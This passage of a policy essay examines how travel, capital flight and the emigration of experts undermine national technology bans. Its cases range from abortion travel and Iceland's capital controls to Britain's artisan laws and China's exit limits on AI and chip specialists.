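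In 2023 Idaho made it a crime to help a minor get an abortion by "recruiting, harboring, or transporting" her while hiding the plan from her parents, even if the abortion takes place in a state where it is legal. In December 2024 a federal appeals court let Idaho enforce the bans on harboring and transporting. It blocked the ban on recruiting because that could cover advice and encouragement, which the Constitution protects as speech. In July 2025 a federal judge struck down a similar recruiting clause in Tennessee.

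Alabama's attorney general threatened to use an old conspiracy law against groups that arranged or paid for adults' trips to other states for abortions. A federal judge ruled in March 2025 that such prosecutions would violate both free speech and the right to travel. He wrote that, by the state's reasoning, it could also prosecute people for planning a bachelor party at Las Vegas casinos, because Alabama bans casino gambling. None of these rulings came from the Supreme Court. Justice Brett Kavanaugh, speaking only for himself, wrote in 2022 that a state may not bar its residents from travelling to another state for an abortion.

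Meanwhile, doctors had begun mailing abortion pills to patients, who then did not need to travel. A state would have this problem even if it could stop every patient at its border. In February 2025, a Texas court ordered a New York doctor to pay more than 100,000 dollars for sending pills to a Texan. A county clerk in New York refused to register the judgment, citing a state law that shields such doctors, and a New York judge upheld the refusal that October. Texas responded with a law, in force since December 2025, that lets private citizens sue people who make or send the pills.

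### When a state may punish what its citizens do abroad

In *Medical Outlaws or Medical Refugees* (2012), the legal scholar Glenn Cohen defines "circumvention tourism" as travel for a service that is legal in the destination but illegal in the patient's home country. In a longer article, *Circumvention Tourism* (2012), he asks when citizens should be able to escape their country's criminal law by travelling to a place that allows what it prohibits.

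States sometimes apply their bans abroad. Britain punishes people who take a girl overseas for genital cutting, and many countries prosecute citizens who abuse children on holiday. When a state bans an act because it seriously harms someone who has not consented and whom the state ought to protect, it has the same reason to punish the act abroad, where the harm is just as bad. A government that punished the act at home but ignored trips abroad to commit it would seem not to believe in its own law.

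This reasoning cannot settle cases where people disagree about whether there is a victim. Someone who regards a fetus as a person with full rights may see little difference between traveling for an abortion and traveling for genital cutting. Others would see the state as pursuing a woman for having lawful medical care. The case for punishing people for what they did abroad therefore depends on how well founded the ban is, which is usually what people in the country already disagree about.

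Cohen also asks whether travel might accommodate cultural or political differences within a society. The majority can keep its ban at home, and the minority can pay to travel somewhere that allows the act. This arrangement seems reasonable if the ban rests on a moral view that many citizens do not share and the act is unlikely to hurt anyone else, but it is a bad one if what citizens make abroad could kill people in the country they left.

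A ban on what citizens do abroad is hard to enforce, because the evidence is in a foreign clinic or laboratory and the police there have no reason to collect it if nobody has broken local law. In 2024 Italy made it a crime, punishable by up to two years in prison, for its citizens to use a surrogate mother anywhere in the world. Couples who break this law return with a baby, which is hard to hide, but a researcher who does banned work abroad may return only with knowledge, which is much harder to detect.

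If a law punishes citizens for doing banned work abroad, those who have done it can avoid punishment by never coming back. The law may deter some people from going, but it may also turn a two-year research visit into permanent emigration, so a country worried about losing its experts should be wary of punishing those who return. A German professor who feared prosecution at home for work in California had one more reason to accept a job there.

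### How travel relieves pressure on a ban and exposes its costs

Travel to England for abortions probably helped Ireland's ban survive, even though the women who went, unlike emigrants, came home and could still vote. A woman who could get to England had less need to fight for a change in the law, and politicians could avoid the subject. In 2010 the European Court of Human Rights held that Ireland's general prohibition was within the state's discretion, partly because women could lawfully travel abroad for an abortion.

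Ireland's abortion ban was hardest on women and girls who could not easily travel abroad. An adult with savings could be back at work within days. A teenager in state care might need a court's permission to go, an asylum seeker needed a visa, and some women could not afford the fare or explain their absence. A patient in the middle of a miscarriage could not travel. In 2012 Savita Halappanavar, a 31-year-old dentist, died of sepsis in a Galway hospital that had refused her request for an abortion during a miscarriage. Investigators criticised both her care and the uncertainty about the law. Her death and the accounts of women who had travelled became central to the campaign for repeal.

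It is uncertain how much travel weakened the ban. Clinics in England and Wales recorded 2,879 abortions for women with Irish addresses in 2018, and doctors in Ireland recorded 6,666 in 2019, the first year of legal services. Part of the increase came from women who would previously have ordered pills online, where their abortions were not counted. The rest may be abortions that the ban would have prevented. Its supporters would say that preventing them saved lives, while its opponents would say that it denied women care.

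Travel abroad may relieve political pressure on a technology ban for longer than it did in Ireland if few people are unable to travel, or if the ban does those people little harm. Hardly any German voter, for example, needs a new stem-cell line. But if a ban withheld a common medical treatment, every family that could not afford the trip would have a reason to vote against it. The government could ease that grievance by paying for the trip, but it may find it hard to explain why it funds a treatment it condemns.

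### Why the aim of a ban matters

When a ban concerns conduct at home, people who leave to do the banned thing do not defeat it. Germany wants its own scientists not to destroy embryos and does not want German demand to encourage others to destroy them. It can achieve the first aim, and much of the second, whatever foreign laboratories do for their own reasons. Bush allowed federal funding for research on older cell lines because, in his words, "the life or death decision has already been made". His policy kept federal money out of research on newer lines even while American scientists pursued that research with Californian money or British partners.

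If a ban is meant to stop anyone from ever building a technology, projects that move abroad can defeat it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a country has 100 projects to develop a dangerous technology, each with an independent 5% chance of success. Without a ban, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95^100, or over 99%. If the country bans the work, and 60 projects close and 40 move abroad, the chance is still 1 − 0.95^40, or 87%.

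A ban that fails in this way might still delay the technology, as Bush's policy slowed American research for two or three years. The delay is useful if the country uses it to build defences or persuade others to join the ban.

Fertility medicine offers a small-scale example. Mitochondrial replacement combines genetic material from a mother and an egg donor so that the child does not inherit certain diseases. American regulators had not approved it, and Congress has since barred them from considering applications. *Circumvention Medical Tourism and Cutting Edge Medicine* (Cohen, 2018) discusses parents who travelled to Mexico for the procedure. A team from a New York clinic treated them there, and their son was born in 2016. The American rules can still keep the technique out of routine use in American clinics, but if their aim had been to prevent any child from ever being born this way, this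 one trip would have defeated it.

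## Capital controls and whether they threaten liberty

A ban that lowered profits across the economy, unlike the limits on stem-cell research and modified crops, might frighten owners of capital into moving their money abroad, which they can do in an afternoon. Governments facing capital flight have often imposed capital controls, which are legal limits or taxes on moving money or assets across a border. None of the governments described below was protecting a technology ban, but their cases are evidence of how well controls keep money in a country and whether a state that restricts money goes on to restrict people.

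### How capital flight feeds on itself

Suppose a restraining country's central bank has promised to sell dollars at 10 crowns each, and people come to expect a price of 10.50 in a month. The factory owner has a million crowns in the bank. If she buys 100,000 dollars today and they are right, she can change them back in a month for 1.05 million crowns. She will leave her money where it is only if her bank pays her about 5% for the month, which compounds to an annual interest rate of 80% (1.05^12 = 1.80). Few firms can borrow at such a rate, so the central bank cannot keep interest rates that high for long. The factory owner doesn't have to be certain that the price will rise, since an even chance of a 10% rise gives her the same expected gain.

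The central bank can instead sell dollars from its reserves to everyone who asks. But each sale shrinks the reserves, which gives depositors who had ignored the rumour a reason to believe it. If the dollars run out, the crown falls and the rumour comes true. Those who sell their crowns first do best, so even owners who like the country and its ban may hurry to get their money out.

A fixed exchange rate makes such a run possible, and it also limits how the government can help industries hurt by the ban. Suppose interest rates are 6% abroad, and the central bank sets 3% at home to help those industries. People who trust the fixed rate can borrow crowns at 3%, change them into dollars and lend the dollars at 6%. The central bank supplies those dollars until it raises its own rate to 6%, lets the crown float or forbids the trade. A country can therefore have only two of three things: a fixed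 exchange rate, free movement of capital, and interest rates of its own choosing. Euro members gave up their own interest rates, Sweden lets its currency float, and China restricts capital.

*Motivating Capital Controls* (Baba, Cervantes and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a familiar argument for controls. It also cites a sceptic, the economist Hélène Rey, who thinks that global booms and slumps constrain a country's interest rates even if its currency floats, as long as capital moves freely. Still, floating would spare a restraining country a run on its reserves. The crown would fall until the remaining sellers found foreign assets too expensive. But imported medicine would also become more expensive, and a cheaper currency might not persuade anyone to build a factory that isn't allowed to use the best machines.

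### The instruments and how they spread

The bluntest capital controls are bans and caps. A state may require its approval for every transfer abroad, or limit how much depositors can withdraw. A tax on outflows allows transfers but makes them more expensive. Repatriation rules require exporters to bring their foreign earnings home, and often to sell them to the central bank. Exit taxes apply when the owner of the assets moves abroad.

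A capital control seldom works alone. If the factory owner may not send money abroad but may still pay for imports, she can order parts worth $600,000 and have a friendly supplier bill her for $1 million. The supplier puts the extra $400,000 into a foreign account for her. Once officials start checking import prices, she can undercharge a foreign customer for her exports and have him hold the difference, so the state then has to inspect exports as well.

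The Bank of England's *The U.K. exchange control* describes how exchange control worked in wartime Britain. Importers handed in two copies of each application to pay a foreign supplier, and officials matched them with the customs record to check that the goods had arrived. The main rules were in place by mid-1940, and most later wartime changes closed loopholes or removed anomalies. France even forbade residents to insure domestic risks with companies abroad.

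Some loopholes are hard to foresee. *Capital Controls in Times of Crisis* (Bhargava, Bouis and colleagues, 2023) recounts how investors got money out of Argentina during the 2001 crisis through American depositary receipts, certificates that trade in New York and represent shares in foreign companies. Investors bought the shares at home in pesos and sold the certificates for dollars, at a large loss. Defenders of controls reply that nobody proposes abolishing taxes because some people evade them (Finance & Development, 2016). That is fair if the aim is to slow an outflow. But each loophole the state closes subjects more ordinary commerce to inspection and adds paperwork for people who never meant to move money abroad.

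### Britain's forty years of controls

For a quarter-century after the Second World War, capital controls were normal in rich democracies. Under the Bretton Woods system, which 44 countries agreed to in 1944, governments fixed their exchange rates and restricted capital so that they could set their own interest rates. Bhargava and colleagues note that financial crises were less common then than after the system collapsed in the early 1970s. The United States removed its most prominent controls in 1974, according to Neely (1999).

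Britain kept its controls from 1939 to 1979. They did not apply to the sterling area, which covered most of the Commonwealth, so an emigrant to Australia could take everything. A family moving to Canada could take £5,000 after 1945, but only £1,000 from 1948. Even £1,000 was nearly three years' pay for a typical male manual worker, so the limit would hardly have affected the nurse, but it would have kept most of the factory owner's fortune in Britain.

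The controls did not prevent the devaluations of the pound in 1949 and 1967, or keep British industry at home. The Bank of England reports that by 1956 the authorities were approving nearly all investments abroad that Britons would run and that promised the country a reasonable benefit. The authorities wanted to protect the currency reserves, and a profitable foreign factory would eventually add to them.

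Margaret Thatcher's government abolished the remaining controls in October 1979, apart from sanctions on Rhodesia. About 775 staff had run them, according to briefing papers from HM Treasury (1979). The papers also explain why ministers did not keep the checks on travellers' requests for currency and companies' plans for foreign factories. Officials had made these checks partly to stop people from using such requests or plans to evade other controls, so the checks had no purpose once those controls were gone. The Treasury expected complaints that abolition was too generous to the rich, and its prepared reply was that the rules had restricted personal freedom since 1939 and the country no longer needed them.

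### France, Malaysia, Iceland and China

François Mitterrand became president of France in May 1981 with a programme of nationalisation, higher wages and a wealth tax. Owners of capital moved money out, and the government made existing capital controls much stricter. It still devalued the franc three times by March 1983, then turned to austerity. In *The role of capital controls in France's economic policy*, a study from the French central bank, Galy (1986) concludes that the controls gave the government some independence over interest rates in the short run but only delayed the devaluations. French firms' direct investment abroad came to 0.46% of national income between 1976 and 1984, compared with 0.49% for the United States and 0.50% for West Germany, which had no such controls. The French figure was nearly as high partly because European treaties exempted about a quarter of the investment.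 The case is discouraging for a government that hopes controls will protect a programme owners of capital dislike.

In 1998, during the Asian financial crisis, Malaysia ended trading in its currency abroad and fixed the exchange rate. From 1 September, foreigners who sold Malaysian shares had to keep the proceeds in the country for a year. In February 1999 the government replaced the waiting period with a tax on withdrawals, which it abolished in 2001. The economy shrank by about 7% in 1998 and grew by about 6% in 1999, but South Korea and Thailand, which had borrowed from the International Monetary Fund, also recovered.

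Rodrik and Kaplan, in *Did the Malaysian Capital Controls Work?*, argue that comparing the countries at the same date is misleading because in the summer of 1998 the crisis was still deepening in Malaysia but easing in the other two. They find that Malaysia recovered faster and lost fewer jobs when each country is measured from the start of its own policy. *Malaysian Capital Controls*, a World Bank paper, objects that most of the foreign money in shares and bonds had already left, and that the currency was by then so cheap that further capital flight was unlikely. It still credits the controls with insuring Malaysia against another shock and giving it time for reforms.

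**Iceland, 2008–2017.** Iceland's banks collapsed in October 2008, when foreigners held easily sold krona assets worth 40% of national income. The IMF made capital controls a condition of its loan. *Iceland's Capital Controls* (Baldursson 2019) gives good evidence that they worked. From 2010, the krona was consistently 30% to 40% weaker in trading outside the country than at the official rate, a gap that traders would have closed if they could have moved money freely. Before the crisis, Icelandic bond yields moved by more than half a point for each one-point move in American yields. Between 2010 and 2014, they hardly responded.

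Iceland's government lifted most of the controls in March 2017, far later than planned, after tightening them several times as traders found loopholes. Baldursson, Portes and Thorlaksson (2023) add in *Capital controls as a bargaining device* that the controls strengthened the state's hand in negotiations with foreign creditors. However, in *Iceland Lifts Capital Controls* (2017), the Ministry of Finance and Economic Affairs admits that they were an "onerous burden", especially for start-ups and firms that worked across borders. Those are the firms a country with a technology ban would most need for developing substitutes.

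In August 2015 China let its currency fall by about 2% in a day, and people expected it to fall further. The central bank's reserves shrank from almost 4 trillion dollars in mid-2014 to just under 3 trillion in January 2017, partly because companies were repaying foreign debts. Chinese residents could already buy no more than 50,000 dollars of foreign currency a year. In May 2016, recorded imports from Hong Kong were more than three times as high as a year earlier, and many economists suspected that much of the increase came from false invoices used to move money out of China. From 2017 residents also had to promise not to spend their foreign currency on foreign property or securities, and officials had begun to block large takeovers of foreign companies. Direct investment abroad fell by 29% that year, and reserves have stayed above 3 trillion dollars since, helped by a weaker dollar.

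### What the studies and the IMF conclude

Bhargava and colleagues examined 63 financial crises in 27 countries between 1995 and 2017. New controls on outflows, introduced during a crisis, had no measurable effect on the amount of capital that left. This is limited evidence against such controls, because governments impose them when outflows are at their worst, so even effective controls would coincide with heavy losses. Countries that already had extensive controls lost less foreign capital. *Effectiveness of Capital Outflow Restrictions* (2014), which covers 37 emerging economies, finds that tightening restrictions reduces net outflows where the economy is strong, institutions are good or existing restrictions are fairly comprehensive. Elsewhere, tightening does not reduce net outflows because it deters new foreign investors.

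A country that restrains technology and has honest, competent officials might therefore do about as well as Iceland. But both studies favour having the system in place before a panic, which means running it in ordinary times, as many governments do. Baba and colleagues calculate that in late 2022 the average country had some restriction on 35% of the types of capital transaction they track, down from 42% in 1999, with outflows more restricted than inflows. Their index gives the same weight to a ban and to a reporting duty that qualifies as a control, so it measures how widespread controls are, not how strict.

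The IMF accepted in 2012 that controls can be useful in certain circumstances, although they should not replace necessary changes in economic policy. Its advice allows controls on outflows mainly in a crisis or when one is imminent. The IMF's *Executive Board Concludes the Review of the Institutional View* (2022) describes a revision that accepted some preventive limits on foreign borrowing but left the advice on outflows unchanged. The directors said that outflow controls outside a crisis, and controls with social or political aims, needed more research. A permanent outflow control to protect a technology ban would fall into both categories. It might qualify for an exception, since the IMF no longer judges whether controls are appropriate if their only purpose is national or international security. Many directors warned against misuse of that exception.

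### Why a permanent ban is harder on controls than a crisis

In a crisis, controls need to hold only until people stop expecting the currency to fall. A technology ban may keep returns at home lower than returns abroad for as long as it lasts, giving people a continuing reason to evade the controls. Suppose capital earns 3% a year at home and 6% abroad, and a smuggler takes 20% to get the factory owner's money out. After *t* years, her money abroad is worth 0.8 × (1.06/1.03)^*t* times what it would have been worth at home, so she is worse off at first but comes out ahead in the eighth year. If evasion cost her 35%, about the size of Iceland's gap between the two exchange rates, she would come out ahead after 15 years. Controls that keep most money in for a decade may therefore let much of it out over a generation.

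Controls also hold some kinds of capital better than others. A bank balance stays if the bank refuses to transfer it. A factory cannot leave, but it wears out. If it loses 5% of its capacity a year and the owner replaces nothing, less than half is left after 14 years, even if no money crosses the border. A foreign company that has never invested in the country can continue to stay out. A limit on transfers would not have forced BASF to make its next investment in plant biotechnology in Germany instead of North Carolina. Know-how can leave by email or with an engineer who moves abroad.

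Capital controls can help a state fund public services. If people cannot lend abroad, they will accept lower interest at home, so the government can borrow cheaply to pay nurses or build hospitals. Savers, including anyone with a pension, bear the cost.

### Whether the rich follow their money

People who own capital may also move abroad themselves. The best evidence comes from wealth taxes, which lower the return on capital for everyone who stays. Jakobsen, Kleven and colleagues (2024) found in Swedish and Danish records that raising the top wealth tax rate by one percentage point reduces the number of wealthy taxpayers by about 2% in the long run. Firms shrank when their owners left, but so few left that their departure barely affected the whole economy.

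People respond more to wealth taxes where moving is easier. Spain let its regions set their own wealth tax in 2011, and Madrid charged nothing. Agrawal, Foremny and Martínez-Toledano found that Madrid's wealthy population grew by 10% relative to other regions within five years. In Switzerland, Brülhart and colleagues (2022) found that cutting a canton's wealth tax by one percentage point raised the wealth its residents reported by at least 43% after six years. About a quarter of that increase came from people moving, and much of the rest reflected house prices, saving and what people chose to declare.

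If a technology ban only lowers returns at home, a resident can invest abroad and still live, pay tax and vote where she is. She couldn't escape a wealth tax that way, because she would owe it on her foreign assets too, and her only legal escape would be to move. Capital controls would stop her from investing abroad and so give her a reason to emigrate. The government would then be tempted to limit what emigrants can take with them, as Britain did, or to tax them when they leave.

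Norway illustrates the second response. It raised its top wealth tax rate to 1.1% in 2022, and several of its richest residents moved to Switzerland. Norwegians who left could once escape tax on their share gains by waiting five years to sell. The government ended that rule in November 2022, and since 2024 it has required emigrants with large gains to pay within 12 years even if they do not sell. Founders of young companies object that they may owe tax on shares that later become worthless. The government replies that the gains arose in Norway. British newspapers reported in autumn 2025 that the Treasury was considering a 20% charge on emigrants' business assets. Advisers warned that clients would leave before the charge took effect, and the government left it out of the budget. East Germans rushed to Berlin in 1961 for a similar reason, as they feared the border would soon close.

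European courts have limited exit taxes without forbidding them. In 2004 the EU's Court of Justice ruled against a French tax that shareholders owed when they moved abroad, because residents who kept their shares owed nothing. Later rulings let a state calculate the tax when a person leaves for another member state, but generally require the state to let her pay later. An exit tax of this kind collects what the owner would have owed at home, but a tax charged at a higher rate than residents pay penalises leaving.

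### From limits on money to limits on people

The economist Friedrich Hayek thought controls on money threatened liberty more than almost any other economic measure. In *The Road to Serfdom* (1944), he argued that a state that decides who may buy foreign currency also decides who may travel or read foreign books, and that exchange control was therefore a decisive step towards totalitarian rule. He was right that controls affect travellers. People could evade them by carrying banknotes abroad, so most of the governments described above rationed how much money people could take on a trip.

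| Country and period | Foreign currency a traveller could buy | Could citizens emigrate? |
|---|---|---|
| Britain, 1945–1979 | None in the winter of 1947–48, £25 a year in 1952, £500 a journey in late 1977 | Yes |
| France, 1983 | 2,000 francs (about 270 dollars) for the rest of the year | Yes |
| Malaysia, from 1998 | The equivalent of 10,000 ringgit (about 2,600 dollars) a trip | Yes |
| Iceland, 2008–2017 | A limited sum, on proof of travel | Yes |
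| China, since 2015 | 50,000 dollars a year | Mostly, but the state holds many officials' passports |

These limits were intrusive. British banks wrote the sums in travellers' passports, and Hansard (1977) records the government adjusting the allowances for holidays, cash gifts and emigrants in a single statement to parliament. Icelanders had to show a plane ticket before a bank would sell them euros, according to Kjarninn's *Iceland back on track eight years after bank collapse* (2017).

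The French were less patient with their limit, which came with a ban on using credit cards abroad. *French flock forth to beat limit on vacation spending* (The Christian Science Monitor, 1983) describes travel agencies staying open until midnight for customers who wanted to leave before the limit took effect. In *On 2,000 francs, it would be hard to fly the French coop* (The Christian Science Monitor, 1983), an anthropologist called it "anti-democratic". A similar measure in 1968 had caused no public protest. Galy cites an estimate that the new limit cut French tourists' spending abroad by about 13% in 1983, assuming they did not find ways round it. The Christian Science Monitor (1983) reported that within weeks the government promised to lift the limit by the end of the year.

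None of the four democracies in these cases went on to stop its citizens from leaving. Britain had four decades to do so, and about a million Britons moved to Australia in that time with their government's help. Iceland is a harder test, because its people had an urgent reason to go. In 2009 about 4,800 more people left the country than arrived, or 1.5% of the population, close to East Germany's losses in a bad year. The state kept their savings in the country but let them leave. Ukraine restricted both the movement of money and the departure of most men of military age in February 2022, but it did so because Russia had invaded, not because the first restriction led to the second.

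Germany is the case that supports Hayek. In 1931, while still a democracy, it introduced exchange controls during a banking crisis, and then a 25% tax on the assets of wealthy emigrants. The Nazis inherited both. In 1934 they lowered the tax threshold from 200,000 marks to 50,000, and they used the tax to rob Jews who fled. Emigrants also had to exchange what remained at a discount that reached 96% by 1939. The regime did not forbid Jews to emigrate until October 1941, but other countries often turned away refugees without money, so taking Jews' property kept some of them from escaping.

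Britain's controls were about as extensive as Germany's and did no comparable harm. The German controls did not bring the Nazis to power, but they gave the new rulers a ready-made staff, set of files and legal power. A country that adopted capital controls to protect a technology ban would be trusting its future governments with the same powers for as long as the ban lasted. It could reduce the danger by making the controls expire unless parliament renewed them, and by guaranteeing every emigrant enough money to settle elsewhere.

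## Stopping people who carry dangerous or valuable knowledge

Capital controls and exit taxes do not stop a researcher who knows how to build a banned technology, because she carries that knowledge in her head. Governments that worry about such people have usually restricted only them and let everyone else leave.

A travel ban on a few thousand experts has less room for error than the Berlin Wall did. East Germany could spare thousands of emigrants a year, but a state guarding a secret can fail because one person left. The secret can also get out without anyone leaving, since a researcher can send a file from home or explain the design to a visitor.

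How much a travel ban helps therefore depends on how much of the knowledge is tacit, meaning skill learned through practice that people cannot fully write down. Suppose, with invented numbers, that over ten years there is a 20% chance that an emigrant takes the knowledge abroad and an independent 20% chance that someone sends it abroad without leaving. The chance that it gets out is 1 − 0.8 × 0.8, or 36%, and stopping all emigration lowers this only to 20%. If the knowledge is mostly tacit and the chance of sending it is 5%, the same ban lowers the total from 24% to 5%.

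Nearly all the states that have tried such controls wanted to keep using a technology and stop rivals from catching up, rather than give it up. Their experience is evidence of how well the controls keep knowledge from spreading, but not of whether a society that gives up a technology needs them.

### Britain's artisans and machines

Britain tried for more than a century to keep its skilled workers at home. An act of 1719 punished anyone who enticed them to practise their trades abroad, at first with a fine of up to £100 and three months in prison. From 1750 the penalty was £500 for each worker and a year in prison. Adam Smith summarised these laws in *The Wealth of Nations*. He wrote that a craftsman abroad who ignored an official warning to come home within six months forfeited his British property and legally became an alien. Smith thought Parliament had sacrificed the "boasted liberty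 of the subject" to the interests of merchants and manufacturers.

France kept recruiting British workers anyway, according to the publisher's description of *Industrial Espionage and Technology Transfer*, a history of the rivalry. One French agent was John Holker, a Catholic born near Manchester who supported the exiled Stuart kings. ERIH's *On Early Technology Transfer* describes how he spent decades obtaining samples and tools for the French government and luring experienced English workmen across the Channel. Parliament responded with more acts. By 1799 they covered equipment for textiles, metalworking, paper, glass, pottery and leather, as well as recruiters of coal miners (Jeremy, *Damming the Flood*, 1977).

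Jeremy studied the records of the Board of Trade, which coordinated much of the effort. He concludes that the policy became steadily more contradictory and harder to enforce between 1780 and 1843, even though the officials were ingenious. One difficulty was telling craftsmen from other passengers. Samuel Mearbeck, a cutler who reached Boston with his tools, told his mother in 1817 that American customs officers had asked whether he had sworn a false oath to get away. He answered with a line of verse that blamed such oaths on whoever demands them.

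Machines were easier to recognise than craftsmen, but people smuggled them out too. *Export Controls During the Industrial Revolution*, a blog post about Jeremy's article, reports that smugglers loaded heavy machinery at major ports and could buy insurance against discovery. Britain also had few officials abroad who could identify offenders. One of the few was an energetic consul in Philadelphia, who once carried his reports to a British ship himself so that American merchants could not intercept them.

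Nobody has a reliable count of the workers who left. The historian David Landes put the number of skilled Britons on the Continent in 1825 at about 2,000 or more. Which workers left may matter more than how many. Samuel Slater, a former apprentice in an English cotton mill, sailed to America in 1789 without drawings and rebuilt the spinning machinery in Rhode Island largely from memory.

Even so, one emigrant was rarely enough to found an industry. In *British Textile Technology Transmission to the United States*, Jeremy finds that Philadelphia's entrepreneurs acquired only portions of the new technology between 1770 and 1820. What they acquired, and when, depended on markets and technical constraints as well as on efforts to help or hinder the transfer. The bans may have slowed the transfer, but their effect is hard to separate from that of the other factors.

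Parliament repealed the laws against artisans emigrating in 1824 but kept the ban on exporting many machines except under licence. A mechanic could now sail to France and build a machine there that he could not legally ship. The policy was also out of date, because the most valuable knowledge had moved from individual craftsmen to small teams and then into machine tools and blueprints. Parliament ended the machinery ban in 1843.

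Britain could tolerate these leaks. If a rival needed ten years to copy a spinning machine instead of five, British manufacturers had five more years of profits. A society that fears a technology gains less from such a delay, unless it uses the time to prepare.

### Paying Soviet weapons scientists to stay

The Soviet Union kept its weapons scientists in the country by refusing to let them travel. After it collapsed in 1991, many could leave and had good reason to. State funding for Russian science fell by 75% between 1991 and 1994, and foreign governments feared that Iran or North Korea would hire scientists who could no longer live on their salaries.

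The United States, the European Union, Japan and Russia agreed in 1992 to found the International Science and Technology Center (ISTC), which opened in Moscow in 1994 and paid weapons scientists to do civilian research at home. According to Hollon's *From Russia, with Labs*, the ISTC arranged joint research with Western organisations and helped commercialise Russian discoveries, but its more important task was to stop weapons expertise from spreading. By its own count, the ISTC has supported more than 70,000 scientists with about a billion dollars, or some 14,000 dollars each over the whole period, including equipment.

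For a decade, it was unclear whether the money kept anyone at home. In a memo for PONARS Eurasia, a network of scholars who study the region, Deborah Yarsike Ball and Theodore Gerber pointed out the lack of evidence that the programmes worked. To help fill that gap, they surveyed more than 600 Russian physicists, chemists and biologists at 20 institutes. *Russian Scientists and Rogue States* (Ball and Gerber, 2005) reports that about a fifth would consider working in a "rogue" state.

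The Wilson Center's *Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue?*, a summary of a lecture Ball gave in December 2004, reports that 21% of the scientists said they might move to Iran, Iraq, Syria or North Korea to work in their fields. The share was 12% among those who had received Western grants and 25% among those who had not. Half the sample had received grants, so these two figures imply an overall share of 18.5%, and the 21% must come from a slightly different calculation. Older scientists, women and people living in or near Moscow were less willing to go. Those who had done weapons-related research were no more or less willing than the rest.

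Ball concluded that "the programs work", but the gap between 12% and 25% probably overstates their effect. Western reviewers presumably chose able scientists with good foreign contacts, who had better prospects anyway. The best comparison group would be the 12% of the sample whose grant applications were rejected, but the summary combines them with people who never applied. The survey could not include anyone who had already left. The atomic energy ministry kept the researchers out of its institutes, so the sample lacked many of the people who knew most about nuclear weapons. The State Department paid for the survey through the same programme that the survey evaluated.

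Even if grants did halve scientists' willingness to go, the benefit would depend on how many experts a foreign project needs. Suppose a hostile state tries to recruit from 1,000 scientists, each with an independent 0.5% chance of accepting. If the project needs one recruit, halving each scientist's chance of accepting lowers the state's chance of success only from over 99% to 92%. If it needs five, the chance of success falls from 56% to 11%. Nuclear weapons take large teams and scarce materials, so grants that hold back only some scientists can still do a lot of good.

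The feared exodus of scientists to hostile states does not seem to have happened on a large scale, although the evidence is patchy. Issues in Science and Technology's *Bioweapons from Russia* quotes a Pentagon adviser's estimate that about 300 scientists from Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons organisation, had emigrated to the United States, Europe and elsewhere. Nobody knew how many had gone to countries that might want such weapons. One former laboratory director, Igor Domaradskij, wrote that he was so desperate for work in March 1992 that he offered his services to the Chinese embassy in Moscow.

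Besides the grants, most scientists had family and language as reasons to stay at home. The law also restricted departures, and it still lets the Russian state delay foreign travel by people who have had access to its most sensitive secrets. A majority of the scientists surveyed favoured controls on weapons researchers' right to work abroad.

Some of the scientists' knowledge also spread abroad while they stayed at home. Parrish and Robinson (2000) observe that the problem increasingly involved foreigners who came to study weapons technology at institutes in the former Soviet Union. In July 1998 the Russian government closed a programme for Iranian students at a technical university in St Petersburg. A travel ban on the professors would not have stopped them from teaching these students.

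### Limits on work in the United States and on travel in Taiwan

In October 2022 the US government barred Americans from supporting the development or production of advanced chips at Chinese factories without a licence, even if the work involves no American parts. The rule applies to citizens and permanent residents anywhere in the world and to anyone in the United States. An American engineer is free to live in Shanghai, but may face up to 20 years in prison for servicing advanced chipmaking equipment there without a licence.

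Employers reacted within days. ASML, a Dutch company that makes the most advanced chip-printing machines, told its American staff to stop serving customers in China. *The Wall Street Journal* counted 43 American citizens among the senior executives of 16 publicly listed Chinese chip companies. They had to get a licence, change their work or change their nationality. Gerald Yin, the founder of the equipment maker AMEC, seems to have changed his nationality. AMEC's annual reports used to describe him as American, but the report for 2024 described him as Chinese.

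The expense of that escape route deters most people. A Chinese company can more easily get round the rule by hiring a Korean or a German with the same skills. The government later exempted Americans who work for companies based in the United States and many allied countries, and relied more on persuading allies to adopt their own controls.

Taiwan has long had trouble keeping its chip engineers from helping competitors. Liang Mong-song, a senior research manager, left the chip maker TSMC in 2009 and later joined its South Korean rival Samsung. TSMC sued, and Taiwanese courts barred him from working for Samsung until the end of 2015. In 2017 he became joint chief executive of SMIC, China's largest chip maker. About two years later, SMIC began mass-producing a much more advanced generation of chips. Other engineers and a great deal of imported equipment also contributed to this advance.

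A 2022 amendment requires some Taiwanese to get official approval before they travel to mainland China. It covers people who work on technologies that the government has listed as critical, if the work receives more than a set share of public money. The requirement normally lasts for three years after they leave the job, and the fine for going without approval is between 2 and 10 million Taiwan dollars (very roughly 60,000 to 300,000 US dollars). They don't need approval to travel elsewhere, so a Chinese recruiter can still meet them in Tokyo, for example. Staff on privately funded projects don't need approval. Taiwan protects the secrets themselves through criminal law, which sets prison terms of up to 12 years for passing critical technologies to foreign powers.

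### China's limits on AI staff

China's controls go further than Taiwan's because they apply to travel anywhere. *中, AI·반도체 핵심 인재 통제 강화⋯가족까지 출국 제한* (정, 2026) reports that for years they mainly affected university researchers, nuclear scientists and employees of state-owned companies. In 2026 the authorities began requiring leading AI specialists at private companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, to get approval before going abroad.

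On 28 September 2026 Bloomberg reported that China had further extended its limits on leaving the country (summarised in InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям*, 2026). Officials had told well-known founders and the heads of strategically important companies about the wider limits. The spouses and children of some AI and chip executives now also needed permission, even for a short trip, and the government planned to add more people over time. The restrictions are not a total ban, and it is unclear whether they cover the families of everyone on the list (黃, *怕都跑去美國？*, 2026). All of this comes from unnamed sources, since the government has published no list.

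Controls become much less targeted when they extend to families. If 1,000 specialists each have a spouse and one child, the state restricts 3,000 people, 2,000 of whom know nothing worth guarding. Officials restrict these relatives because, as in East Germany, a traveller whose family is at home is more likely to come back.

Bloomberg suggested that the policy could make ambitious specialists choose early in their careers between staying in China and leaving. A new graduate can still leave without permission. If she expects to need permission once she is good at her job, she has a reason to go now, as East Germans had in 1961. The state then keeps its established experts but loses some of their likely successors.

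### The sale of Manus

Manus is an AI agent, a program that independently carries out tasks such as browsing the web and writing reports. The start-up behind it, Butterfly Effect, began in China in 2022 and had offices in Beijing and Wuhan. *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026) reports that in the summer of 2025 Butterfly Effect turned Manus into a Singapore company and laid off staff in China. That December the American company Meta bought Manus for more than 2 billion dollars.

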